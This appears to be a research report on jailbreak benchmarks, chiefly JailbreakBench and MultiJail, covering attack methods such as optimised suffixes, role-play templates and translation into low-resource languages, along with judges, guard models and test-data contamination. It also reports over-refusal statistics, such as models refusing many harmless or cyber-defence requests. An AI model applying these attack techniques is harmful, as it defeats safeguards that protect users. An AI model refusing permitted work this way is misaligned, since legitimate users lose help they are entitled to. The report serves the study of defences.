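# Jailbreak benchmarks and the overlap between test and training data

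## Jailbreaks, defences and how they are tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn during training to refuse some requests, such as those for a fraudulent email or for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful requests, to measure how well a model, or a filter around it, resists jailbreaks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 such requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Another benchmark, MultiJail, has requests in several languages. Both sets are public, so their prompts, or similar ones, can end up in the data that developers use to train defences. A defence may then score well on the benchmark but still fail against a new attack.

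According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), organisations test a model with thousands of jailbreak attempts before deploying it, and use the results to help decide whether it is ready for the public.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, which means that the attacker is the user at the keyboard. (In an indirect attack the hostile text sits in a web page or document that the model reads.) Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search: given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P for which

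JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = true.

G corresponds to what benchmarks call a behaviour, a single harmful request before any attack is applied. P is the text that reaches the model, and LLM(P) is the model's response. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response counts as harmful. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), sorts the ways of turning G into P into manual, optimisation-based, generation-based (another language model writes the prompt), implicit (the prompt disguises its intent, sometimes by translation) and multi-turn attacks. A defence's training data may include the behaviour, the attack's wording, or both.

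### Three kinds of defence

A defence is anything used to stop jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages, from data cleaning to a check on the finished answer, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts them into three levels of protection. Tracing training data only requires separating safety training, processing around the model, and guard models.

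Safety training changes the model itself. NIST describes a typical training sequence that begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from huge amounts of raw internet data. The model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of ideal responses. Next, people compare alternative answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce the kind of answers they preferred. Safety training takes place in the stages after pre-training. Its data are typically harmful requests with refusals, harmless requests with helpful answers, and sometimes known jailbreak prompts. Large datasets can be derived from relatively few original prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) automatically expanded 2,500 harmful English prompts from an existing dataset into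 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, most of them for training.

Processing around the model checks or changes the input or output text and leaves the model itself unchanged. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches the gibberish that some automated attacks append. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reviews other methods in this group, which paraphrase the prompt, cut it into different units before the model reads it, or add a reminder to behave safely. Most of these methods need no harmful prompts for training, although somebody has to choose the settings. But some add an automatically optimised defensive text, and the developer must pick the prompts on which to optimise it. Others use a guard model. Chao and colleagues ran two of their processing defences, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, with Llama Guard, so these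 defences indirectly relied on Llama Guard's training data.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An input guard reads the request before the main model does. An output guard reads the response, so it can catch harm that the request did not reveal (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). Guard models depend on labelled examples more directly than any other defence. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, Llama Guard's developers collected examples and had people annotate them, ShieldGemma's used synthetic text, WildGuard's combined collected and synthetic text, and PolyGuard's added translations. The input guard that preceded HaloGuard 2.0 had a corpus of about 1.26 million prompts.

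Many guard models are fine-tuned language models. Llama Guard is based on Llama 2, and HaloGuard 2.0 on a small Qwen model. A test prompt can therefore appear in the base model's pre-training data or in the labelled data used for fine-tuning. The second is usually more serious because the labelled data pairs the prompt with the correct answer.

### What the scores count

Attack success rate is the share of behaviours, or of prompts, for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. If an attacker tries ten prompts for each behaviour and exactly one works for each behaviour, the rate is 100% per behaviour and 10% per prompt. Papers use both denominators, so their figures may not be comparable. The rate also depends on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that changing the judge can alter both the apparent strength of an attack and the gains credited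 to a defence.

A guard model's detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags. Wang and colleagues instead report the share that gets past the guard. Detection rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past the guard and the model behind the guard answers it. If a guard flags 90 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses seven of the ten that get through, the detection rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 3%.

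Neither number measures how a defence affects ordinary users. That requires the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a defence blocks. When the model itself refuses harmless prompts, researchers usually call it over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones.

The invented figures below show why the false positive rate has to be reported with the other two. Four defences each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For simplicity, the model answers every prompt that a defence lets through.

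| Defence | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Block on suspicious words | 80 | 20 | 35 |
| Selective guard model | 92 | 8 | 4 |

Because there are 100 prompts of each sort, the counts are also percentages. From left to right, they are the detection rate, attack success rate and false positive rate. Choosing a defence by attack success rate alone would favour the one that refuses everything, which makes the chatbot unusable.

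Real systems show milder versions of this. Neuwinger and colleagues found that two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, complied with none of 200 harmful English prompts, giving both an attack success rate of zero. But GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts built to resemble the harmful ones, while Olmo refused 4.6%. The true rates may be lower, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Such refusals affect people doing legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

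Even a small false positive rate can matter a lot, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. If the selective guard from the table screened 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, it would stop 92 of the harmful prompts and block 3,996 harmless ones.

A guard model usually gives each prompt a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), this trade-off governs practical guard design. AUC ("area under the curve") describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. With 100 prompts of each sort there are 10,000 possible pairs, and if the harmful prompt scores higher in 9,500 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives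 1. A defence that refuses everything in effect gives every prompt the same score, and because ties count as half, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, a guard with an AUC of 0.99 can still block a third of all harmless prompts if the operator sets the threshold badly.

### Why test prompts stay out of training

Another useless defence would get a perfect score on all four of these measures. A filter could store the 100 harmful test prompts and block a message only if it matches one of them exactly. On the test, it would have a detection rate of 100%, an attack success rate of zero, a false positive rate of zero and an AUC of 1. But it would miss any of those prompts if a single word were changed.

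*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes machine learning's standard precaution against this as "one simple trick". The data is split into a training set, which developers can use as they like, and a test set, which is used to rank their models. The test set is called held-out because the model never learns from it. Its prompts stand in for all the prompts that nobody has collected yet, and the score predicts how the model will do on those.

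Predicting how well a defence will work in use is harder than usual for jailbreaks, because attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working. *GuardrailAgent* notes that detectors trained on limited data often do poorly on new kinds of attack. A test that resembles the training data too closely therefore makes a defence look more effective than it will be.

### Five degrees of overlap

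Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, think all researchers can agree that test data should never appear in the training set. There is much less agreement about what counts as appearing there. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, report that the field has no unified definition of this problem, usually called contamination. Singh and Kocyigit (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, find it "surprisingly difficult" to say precisely which examples count as contaminated. It is easier to treat contamination as a matter of degree.

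Suppose a guard model's job were to block questions about cakes, and the test contained the prompt "How do I bake a lemon cake without an oven?" The training data might contain:

1. The same text: "How do I bake a lemon cake without an oven?"
2. A near copy: "how do i bake a lemon cake without any oven??"
3. A paraphrase: "My oven is broken. Is there another way to make a lemon sponge?"
4. A translation: "Comment faire un gâteau au citron sans four ?"
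5. A different prompt from the same source: "How do I ice a carrot cake without butter?", by the same writer and for the same collection.

Overlap is a general term that covers all five. A plain text search finds the first kind, and also the second if it allows for small changes. It misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out, and a translation may share no words with the original. According to Cheng and colleagues, some researchers count both as contamination. That seems right for a guard model, because a classifier that has learned to block a question in French has a large advantage on the same question in English. How much the wording differs is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that on reasoning and coding tests, training items with the same content in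 different words can raise scores about as much as exact copies.

Whether the fifth degree counts as contamination is disputed. A developer who splits a collection at random, trains on one half and tests on the other has followed the textbook method, and many would say there is no contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) explicitly excludes such data from its definition. Yet in its experiments on summarising and question answering with GPT-2 Large, an older model, training on such data often helped as much as training on the test data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "task contamination" for something close to this, and treats the presence of test items or near-duplicates as more severe.

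Prompts from one source share patterns. In the cake example, both questions run "How do I … without …?", and a guard model could learn that pattern instead of learning anything about cakes. It would then do well on the rest of the collection but miss a user who types "lemon cake, no oven, go". *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers of malicious prompts have this weakness, and that their scores on the usual test samples overstate how well they do on prompts from new sources. A score can mislead in this way without any bad faith, because it measures only how the defence handles more prompts of a kind it already knows, which is less than readers tend to assume.

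*SalamahBench* (2026) reports that the training and test sets for PolyGuard, a guard model, both derive from WildGuard's data. Lenin and colleagues trained the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, another guard model, on that training set. It scored 5.0 points higher than the strongest rival on PolyGuard's test set, but some of that lead may come from familiarity with the source data. Neuwinger and colleagues used a stricter split, dividing their original prompts before expanding them so that no paraphrase or translation of a test prompt could enter training. This rules out the first four degrees of overlap within their own collection. The fifth remains because the training and test prompts still come from the same dataset, but the researchers also kept a second test set, from a different benchmark, entirely out of training.

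## JailbreakBench: what it contains and what its scores measure

Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench because jailbreak researchers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, and many withheld their prompts, so others could not repeat the tests. The benchmark standardises most of the procedure. The tester takes 100 harmful behaviours, finds or loads a jailbreak prompt for each, and sends the prompts to a model under fixed settings. A judge then labels every response, and the attack success rate is the percentage of behaviours that drew a harmful response.

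### The requests

The 100 behaviours fall equally into ten categories, which Chao and colleagues chose with OpenAI's usage policies in mind: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual and adult content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. They wrote 55 themselves, sometimes using a language model for ideas, and took 45 from older datasets. Many existing datasets contained duplicates or requests that no text could fulfil, so they made sure each behaviour was distinct and achievable in writing.

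One of the harmful requests concerns setting up a fraudulent charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have illegally misused donations. A defence that reacts to words such as "charity" and "illegally" would block both. The harmless half of the benchmark is meant to detect such defences. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these harmless requests are borderline and that AI companies might disagree about whether to refuse them, so a refusal rate slightly above zero is not always a fault.

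### Stored prompts and fixed settings

According to JailbreakBench's website, anyone who submits an attack must also submit its artifacts. Each artifact contains the jailbreak prompt, the model's response, the verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries. The collection began with four attacks. PAIR uses a second language model to write the prompts, and GCG finds them by automated optimisation. The third attack uses a popular handwritten template from the website Jailbreak Chat, and the fourth, "Prompt with random search", combines a handwritten template with an automated search.

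Storing the prompts greatly reduces the number of queries needed for testing. GCG used an average of 256,000 queries per behaviour against Vicuna, one of the test models, whereas replaying a stored prompt takes one.

The 2024 version covered two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, and two closed ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The software sets the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) and should give the same answer each time. Even so, running an open model through a cloud service instead of locally changed the attack success rate by up to 3 percentage points. The software also stops each response after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so an attack may count as failed if the harmful part of the response comes only after a long preamble.

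JailbreakBench also fixes the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, but the prompt differs between models. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only describes a chat with a helpful and polite assistant. This difference may explain part of any gap between the two models' scores. It does not affect comparisons of two defences on the same model.

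### Choosing the judge

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses and added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The majority label counted as correct. Six candidate judges then labelled all 300 examples:

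| Judge | Agreement with the human labels | Harmless responses called harmful | Harmful responses called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching checks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a successful jailbreak. It produces many false positives because a response can omit these phrases and still contain nothing harmful.

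The percentages in the table are consistent with a set of 110 harmful and 190 harmless responses. If so, Llama-3-70B made 28 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29, which is no real difference. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, whereas GPT-4 was expensive to query and OpenAI could change it at any time. They instruct the judge to label a response harmful only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail, so an answer that opens with "Sure" and then offers nothing useful counts as safe.

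The 11.6% false alarm rate does not apply to every use of the benchmark. If the judge called 11.6% of all harmless responses harmful, a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of about 12%, but Llama-2 scored exactly zero against two of the four attacks. The judge evidently classifies plain refusals correctly and makes its mistakes on more ambiguous responses, so its error rate depends on which responses it is given.

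### Comparisons of judges in 2026

Newer tests rank the judges differently. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, JailbreakBench's method came last of six on a set of 400 human-labelled responses, with an F1 score of 81.2%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.) HarmBench's classifier scored 88.5%. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best with 92.5%. But every method that needs a general-purpose model ran on the same Qwen model, so the comparison tested JailbreakBench's instructions without Llama-3-70B, the model they were written for.

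*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* likewise reports that HarmBench's classifier agreed best with human labels, both with and without defences. In 2024, its agreement was only 78.3%. The choice of test examples probably explains much of the difference. Chao and colleagues noticed that many of the classifier's false alarms were on harmless XSTest requests, which aren't included when testers measure attack success.

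The model used as a judge can matter as much as its instructions. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 330 responses that contained no explicit refusals. StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, had an F1 score of 37.5% with GPT-4o mini. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports 85.0% for StrongREJECT on the same responses with the Qwen model. Accuracy can also be misleading. In the *JailMeter* test, a judge based on Llama Guard missed all 73 successful jailbreaks but was still right 77.9% of the time, because the rest of the 330 responses were not successes.

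*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares jailbreak judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. At these error rates, if 50 of 100 attacks really succeeded, the classifier would report about 58 successes, the chat model with the highest recall between 35 and 40, and the one with the lowest recall three or four.

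Such errors can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an experiment where a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Two JailbreakBench scores are comparable only if the same judge produced both, and papers that borrow the benchmark's behaviours often use their own judge.

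A shared judge does not remove the problem entirely. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges in 57% to 100% of cases. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start. A defence that only taught a model to apologise before giving a harmful answer could therefore lower its measured attack success rate without making anyone safer. The framing reversed at most 6.7% of the trained classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

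### The 2024 results

The original results describe models that are now several generations old, so their interest is mostly historical. These are the attack success rates that Chao and colleagues measured with no added defence:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak Chat template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
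| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama-2 looked almost impossible to jailbreak under the first three attacks, but the fourth succeeded on 90 of the 100 behaviours. The handwritten template worked only on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against that template because it was so popular.

Chao and colleagues also split the results by where the behaviours came from. Attacks mostly did better on behaviours borrowed from older public datasets than on new ones. For example, prompt with random search succeeded against Llama-2 on 85% of the new behaviours and on 93% to 100% of the borrowed ones. One might expect the opposite if developers had already trained their models on the older datasets, so this is evidence against an effect of overlap. The evidence is weak because the groups are small and cover different mixtures of topics, and Chao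 and colleagues attribute the difference to those mixtures.

For defences, they took the prompts that had been found on each undefended model and replayed them with a defence in place. Vicuna's results show the pattern best:

| Defence on Vicuna | PAIR | GCG | Jailbreak Chat template | Prompt with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 4% | 73% | 68% |
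| Perplexity filter | 69% | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 17% | 1% | 24% |
| Synonym substitution | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| Removing non-dictionary words | 61% | 18% | 89% | 91% |

SmoothLLM tries ten randomly altered copies of each prompt. Erase-and-Check deletes stretches of the prompt and checks what is left. Synonym substitution only swaps each word for a synonym with a probability of 5%, yet no stored attack had a success rate above 24% against it on any of the four models.

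### Why replayed attacks give only a lower bound

That last result is limited evidence that the defence works. The stored prompts had succeeded against a model with no defence, and the people who made them had no reason to look for prompts that would survive a change of wording. An attacker who knows about the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which means searching until a prompt gets through.

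Let *s* be the share of behaviours on which the stored prompts succeed against a defended model, and *w* the share on which the best possible attack would succeed. The attacker is free to use the stored prompts, so every behaviour that counts towards *s* also counts towards *w*. Therefore

*s* ≤ *w* ≤ 100%.

Replaying the prompts measures *s* but doesn't show how far *w* lies above it. With synonym substitution on Vicuna, the result for PAIR's stored prompts shows only that *w* is between 22% and 100%. The 2% result for Prompt with random search doesn't change that range, because a low result for one attack can't lower the minimum set by another.

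Replaying prompts from a single attack can make a defense look much more effective than it is. The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but it let through almost all prompts from other attacks.

Replays on closed models are also unreliable if the provider changes the model between measurements. On GPT-3.5, the same filter appeared to reduce PAIR's success rate from 71% to 17%, although it had made no difference to PAIR on Vicuna. PAIR's prompts are fairly ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter should let them through. The drop may instead be due to a change OpenAI made to GPT-3.5 between the two measurements.

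In their data card, a standard description of a dataset and its proper uses, Chao and colleagues advise against testing a defence only on existing attacks, and especially only on precomputed prompts. They recommend adaptive attacks, which take skill and computing time, whereas the stored prompts load with one line of code.

### Rules against gaming, and a missing one

JailbreakBench doesn't allow attacks or defences to use its Llama-3-70B judge. An attacker with access to the judge could search for responses that fool it, and a defence could block whatever it labels harmful. The maintainers may also inspect artifacts by hand and flag entries in which the judge has mislabelled many harmless responses as harmful.

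The maintainers also flag any defence or model that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This threshold is so high that it catches little besides defences that refuse everything. Llama-2, with no added defence, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. A chatbot that refused 60% of legitimate requests would be close to useless, but it would not be flagged. The absence of a flag therefore means very little, and the refusal rate itself is more informative. Chao and colleagues describe the harmless set as a quick sanity check that cannot replace a proper test of usefulness.

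No published rule bars a developer from training a defence on the 100 behaviours. The data card lists the dataset's use as "validation", which in machine learning usually means checking a model rather than training it, but nobody enforces this guidance.

Chao and colleagues intended the JailbreakBench artifacts partly for training. They write that the stored prompts can serve as "an initial dataset for adversarial training against jailbreaks", and they call fine-tuning on such prompts a promising way to make models more resistant. On the JailbreakBench website, they again express the hope that the artifacts will speed up safety training. They shared the artifacts with leading AI companies before publishing them, so some developers may have had the prompts before the public did.

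There is a good argument for this policy. Known jailbreaks are dangerous, most of the attack code was already public, and it would be odd to ask developers to leave a known vulnerability unpatched to keep a test clean. But the policy makes scores harder to interpret. A developer can train on the stored prompts and then report the result of replaying them without breaking any rule, and the score may reflect little more than memorization. After the artifacts were released, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues attribute to safety patches. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the patches stopped GCG in general or only the published prompts.

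### What the score leaves out

The attack success rate gives every behaviour the same weight, so a response with tailored legal advice raises it as much as one that helps somebody cause physical harm. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this sort of problem with a dataset of unambiguously harmful questions, including some about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Attacks were less successful on it than on three other datasets, but JailbreakBench was not one of them.

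The score also leaves out how much effort an attack takes, although the leaderboard shows the average number of queries beside it. An attack that succeeds on its second query can have the same success rate as one that needs a quarter of a million, but the two pose different risks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks models by the estimated cost of jailbreaking them reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

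JailbreakBench's rules also exclude attacks that change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer, and the test covers only text, not images or audio. Real attackers have these options with some systems.

Scores also vary by chance, and Chao and colleagues gave no error bars. If the 100 behaviours were a random sample of all harmful requests, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The behaviours were hand-picked, so the real uncertainty is harder to state and probably larger. A difference of a few points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

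### Use in 2025 and 2026

Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, papers had borrowed its behaviours, its artifacts or its judge's instructions, and Google's Gemini team was among the users. Other tests have since reused parts of it. The dataset JailbreakQR, for example, takes questions from JailbreakBench and one other benchmark. In 2026, JailbreakBench's own judge came last when tested on 400 human-labelled responses from JailbreakQR.

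Defence papers still use the stored prompts. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence for models whose internals are not accessible, includes JailbreakBench artifacts among its test attacks. It replaces the standard judge with GPT-4o, after checking that model against three human experts on 50 responses from each type of attack. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts' majority labels was 0.983, compared with 0.991 among the experts. Because the judge is different, the results are not directly comparable with scores on JailbreakBench's leaderboard.

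It is uncertain whether JailbreakBench scores still distinguish good models from bad ones. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a Stanford collection of item-by-item results from 270 benchmarks, includes JailbreakBench data on ten AI systems under five jailbreak methods. The JailbreakBench entry is labeled "Saturation status: Yes", with no threshold or reason given. The *HarmBench* entry also has a "Yes", but the *PKU-SafeRLHF* entry has a "No", so the label is not automatic for safety datasets.

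Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the five best models no longer separate them. AIMS may use a different definition. If it uses this one, the label would mean that the leading systems in its data score about the same on JailbreakBench. Their scores could be similar because the systems resist new jailbreaks equally well, or because their developers have all trained on the same public prompts.

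## MultiJail: what it contains and what its scores measure

JailbreakBench's behaviours are all in English. A model that refuses them may still answer the same requests in Thai or Bengali, because developers have concentrated their safety training on English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail to measure this gap. It contains 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, or 3,150 items in total. It has no harmless prompts, so testers need another dataset to measure the false positive rate.

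### Prompts and languages

MultiJail's 315 English prompts cover 18 safety issues, including weapons and substance abuse. Fifteen come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from an Anthropic dataset. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. Because all ten versions of a prompt have the same meaning, a tester can compare results across languages directly and can also use the translations to look for overlap with training data.

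Deng and colleagues sorted the nine languages into tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that supplies much of the pre-training text for most language models.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Above 1% | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai |
| Low-resource | Below 0.1% | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |

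Later papers, such as *Soteria* (2025), which presents a multilingual defence, often keep these tiers. The tiers are a poor guide to how many people speak a language. Bengali is in the lowest tier despite having about 285 million native speakers. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) adds that broad benchmarks treat Bengali as one uniform language, although people write it in different ways.

### With and without a jailbreak text

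MultiJail has two settings, which Deng and colleagues call "unintentional" and "intentional". In the unintentional setting, the tester sends only the translated prompt. They chose that name because a Thai speaker could get a harmful answer this way without trying to defeat any safeguard. In the intentional setting, the tester combines the translated prompt with AIM, an English role-play text that had the most votes on the website Jailbreak Chat in September 2023. Jailbreak Chat also supplied one of JailbreakBench's attacks.

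Results from the two settings differ greatly, so a MultiJail score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the setting. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), for example, uses only the plain translated prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, calls MultiJail the "empirical backbone" of research on the safety gap between languages, but criticises it for covering only standard translation.

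### Three verdicts

JailbreakBench's judge decides only whether a response is harmful. MultiJail's judge has three labels. A safe response refuses the request or contains nothing harmful. An unsafe response contains harmful content or directly answers the harmful request. An invalid response is irrelevant or doesn't form natural sentences. The main score is the unsafe rate, which is the attack success rate under another name:

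unsafe rate = unsafe responses / (safe + unsafe + invalid responses).

Google Translate turns each response into English, and then GPT-4 labels it. In a pilot study of 15 prompts in 30 languages, Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human evaluators' labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. But the human evaluators also read the Google translations, so this figure doesn't show how often translation made a garbled response look sensible or a sensible one look garbled.

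"Invalid" seems to be the hardest label to apply. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), human annotators agreed on 96.5% of safe responses and 95.8% of unsafe ones, but on only 90.2% of invalid ones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on Llama-3-8B's responses to all 3,150 prompts. The shares they labelled invalid differed by 3.36 percentage points, and the shares they labelled unsafe by 1.93. A two-point difference is small for a model with an unsafe rate of 30%, but for some recent models, with rates of around 2%, the choice of judge could halve or double the score.

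### The 2023 results

Deng and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date. These are their unsafe rates:

| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT with AIM | GPT-4 with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| High-resource average | 4.34% | 3.60% | 81.90% | 40.21% |
| Medium-resource average | 11.32% | 4.13% | 81.48% | 37.14% |
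| Low-resource average | 14.92% | 10.16% | 79.37% | 44.76% |
| Bengali alone | 28.25% | 12.70% | 83.17% | 38.41% |
| Average of the nine | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |

In English, the plain prompts drew two unsafe answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4. In Bengali they drew 89 and 40.

Deng and colleagues conclude from the tier averages that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali. ChatGPT's unsafe rates in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, were 7.94% and 8.57%, well below the 18.10% in Thai, a medium-resource language, and its rate in Swahili was the same as in Vietnamese. GPT-4 fits the pattern better, since its rate was higher in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the other six.

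With AIM, the language tiers made little difference to ChatGPT's unsafe rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text dominates the model's behaviour, whatever the language of the request. Translating AIM along with the request reduced ChatGPT's average unsafe rate from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, perhaps because the model didn't fully understand the instructions. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that high-resource languages were safer under ordinary harmful requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones.

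An average over languages also understates the risk, because an attacker can try several. When Deng and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if it drew an unsafe answer in any language, the rate for plain prompts rose to 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4. With AIM, the rates were 99.37% and 79.05%. Machine-translated prompts worked about as well on ChatGPT as human-translated ones, with average unsafe rates of 11.15% and 10.19% respectively, so an attacker would not need to speak the languages.

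These combined rates are lower than one might expect from the separate ones. Let *p*₁ to *p*₉ be the unsafe rates in the nine languages. If failures in different languages were independent, the share of prompts that failed in at least one would be

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₉),

which comes to about 63% for ChatGPT and 43% for GPT-4. The real rates are lower because the same prompts tend to fail in several languages. Some requests are evidently hard for a model to recognise as harmful in whatever language they arrive.

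### What a low unsafe rate can hide

A model that barely reads a language can have a low unsafe rate simply because it writes nonsense. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, shows this most clearly:

| Vicuna's responses | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.14% | 37.78% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 23.49% | 1.90% | 74.60% |

Vicuna's unsafe rate is much lower in Bengali than in English, but excluding invalid responses, 93% of its Bengali responses are unsafe, compared with 60% in English. The unsafe rate is still the better measure of immediate harm, since a garbled answer is of little use to anyone. However, it is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer improved the model's Bengali without adding safety training.

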